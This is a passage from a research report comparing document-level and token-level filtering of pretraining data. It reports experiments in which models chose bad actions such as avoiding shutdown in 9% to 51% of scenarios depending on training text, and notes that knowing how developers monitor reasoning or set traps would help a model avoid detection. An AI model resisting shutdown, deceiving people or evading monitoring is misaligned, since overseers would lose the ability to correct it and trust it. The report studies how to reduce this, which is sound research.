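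Two other models each trained on the unfiltered corpus plus a set of synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set, AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly, and in the other they behaved well. The researchers then told each finished model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

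| Training text | Bad action chosen, scenarios based on articles | Bad action chosen, scenarios based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI dropped | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the synthetic documents on the scenarios in the first column and left out the textbook scenarios in the second, so the second column is the fairer test. On the textbook scenarios, dropping documents nearly halved the rate of bad choices, and adding bad examples made no difference. Adding good examples reduced the rate far more than filtering did, and combining the two worked about as well as adding good examples alone.

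This is evidence that filtering by document can change a model's disposition, but not that it is the best way to do so. The blocklist removed favorable and neutral discussion of AI along with the alarming kind. The good examples often describe an AI that considers a harmful action, explains why it is tempting, and rejects it. Like Essay B, they are mixed documents. A filter that dropped every document containing a plan to deceive would drop them too, and a filter that masked the plan would let the model learn the refusal but little of the reasoning that leads to it.

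Tice and colleagues suspect that their filtered model did worse than the one with good examples because its training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a decision. That agrees with the argument for keeping toxic text so that a model can learn to recognize it. After the researchers tuned all the models to follow instructions, the model trained on bad examples even behaved better than the unfiltered one. Early exposure plausibly made the bad behavior easier to suppress later, as with the 4chan posts in Li and colleagues' experiment.

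A developer may also be able to change a model's disposition late in training and with relatively few examples, but has to start early to prevent it from learning a subject. Rathi and Radford lost most of the benefit of filtering medicine when they began only after 40% of training. Tice and colleagues got much of the benefit of good examples by adding them in the last 1% of pretraining. After further tuning, their model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many good examples throughout.

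These results may not generalize far. The scenarios are short multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the honest option on a questionnaire may still deceive someone in the middle of a long task. The researchers trained each model only once. They also note that the safety data in their later tuning dealt more with misuse and toxic language than with deception, so a company's own safety training might narrow the differences.

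None of this compares dropping documents with masking tokens. Rathi and Radford hypothesize that their findings extend to misalignment, but no published experiment seems to test this directly. Such an experiment would start from one corpus and train two models, dropping the documents about misbehaving AI for one and masking only the sentences that describe the misbehavior for the other, and then give both models the same scenarios.

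The answer may depend on what the developer means by a disposition. Some of the relevant text is ordinary technical knowledge, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning or set traps to see whether it will cheat. A model without this knowledge would be worse at avoiding detection. There is little reason to expect token filtering to work differently on these passages than on medical ones, if a classifier can find them.

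A tendency to lie is different because a model may learn it from how whole stories turn out, in which case no short span contains it. The closest experiments on tokens concern habits of style. Editing the fine-tuning data worked for the coding habits that Tyagi and colleagues had planted there, but not for the bold type that Rosser and Lee's model had probably learned earlier. To remove a disposition by editing tokens, a developer would likewise have to edit every part of the training data from which the model learns it, including text in which no single sentence looks wrong.

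### The evidence by target

The table compares the evidence for filtering by document and by token. Nobody seems to have directly compared the two for dispositions. In the comparison for private values, nearly every training example mixed those values with other text, and the comparison for toxic style covered only the last part of pretraining.

| Target | Dropping documents | Acting on tokens | Largest models tested | Main gaps |
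|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Filtered models scored near chance on dangerous biology with the answer options hidden (O'Brien and colleagues) | Removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering, and made refusals more accurate (Rathi and Radford) | 6.9 billion parameters for documents, 1.8 billion for tokens | No direct comparison on weapons-related knowledge or at commercial scale |
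| Toxic style | The model that never trained on the rejected Reddit documents wrote the least toxic text but was worst at recognizing toxicity (Wang and colleagues) | Masking improved recognition, with far less toxic output than normal training (Wang and colleagues) | 1 billion | No masked model trained from scratch at this size, and no test of quotations with and without criticism |
| Private values | Protected the values, but the model solved fewer than half as many coding tasks (Tyagi and colleagues) | Protected the values equally well and kept the coding ability (Tyagi and colleagues) | 20 billion, fine-tuning only | Pretraining from scratch tested only at 124 million parameters |
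| Disposition | Bad choices fell from 40% to 22% on scenarios based on textbooks (Tice and colleagues) | No direct test, and mixed results on habits of style | 6.9 billion for documents | No comparison of the two units, and no test in long, realistic tasks |
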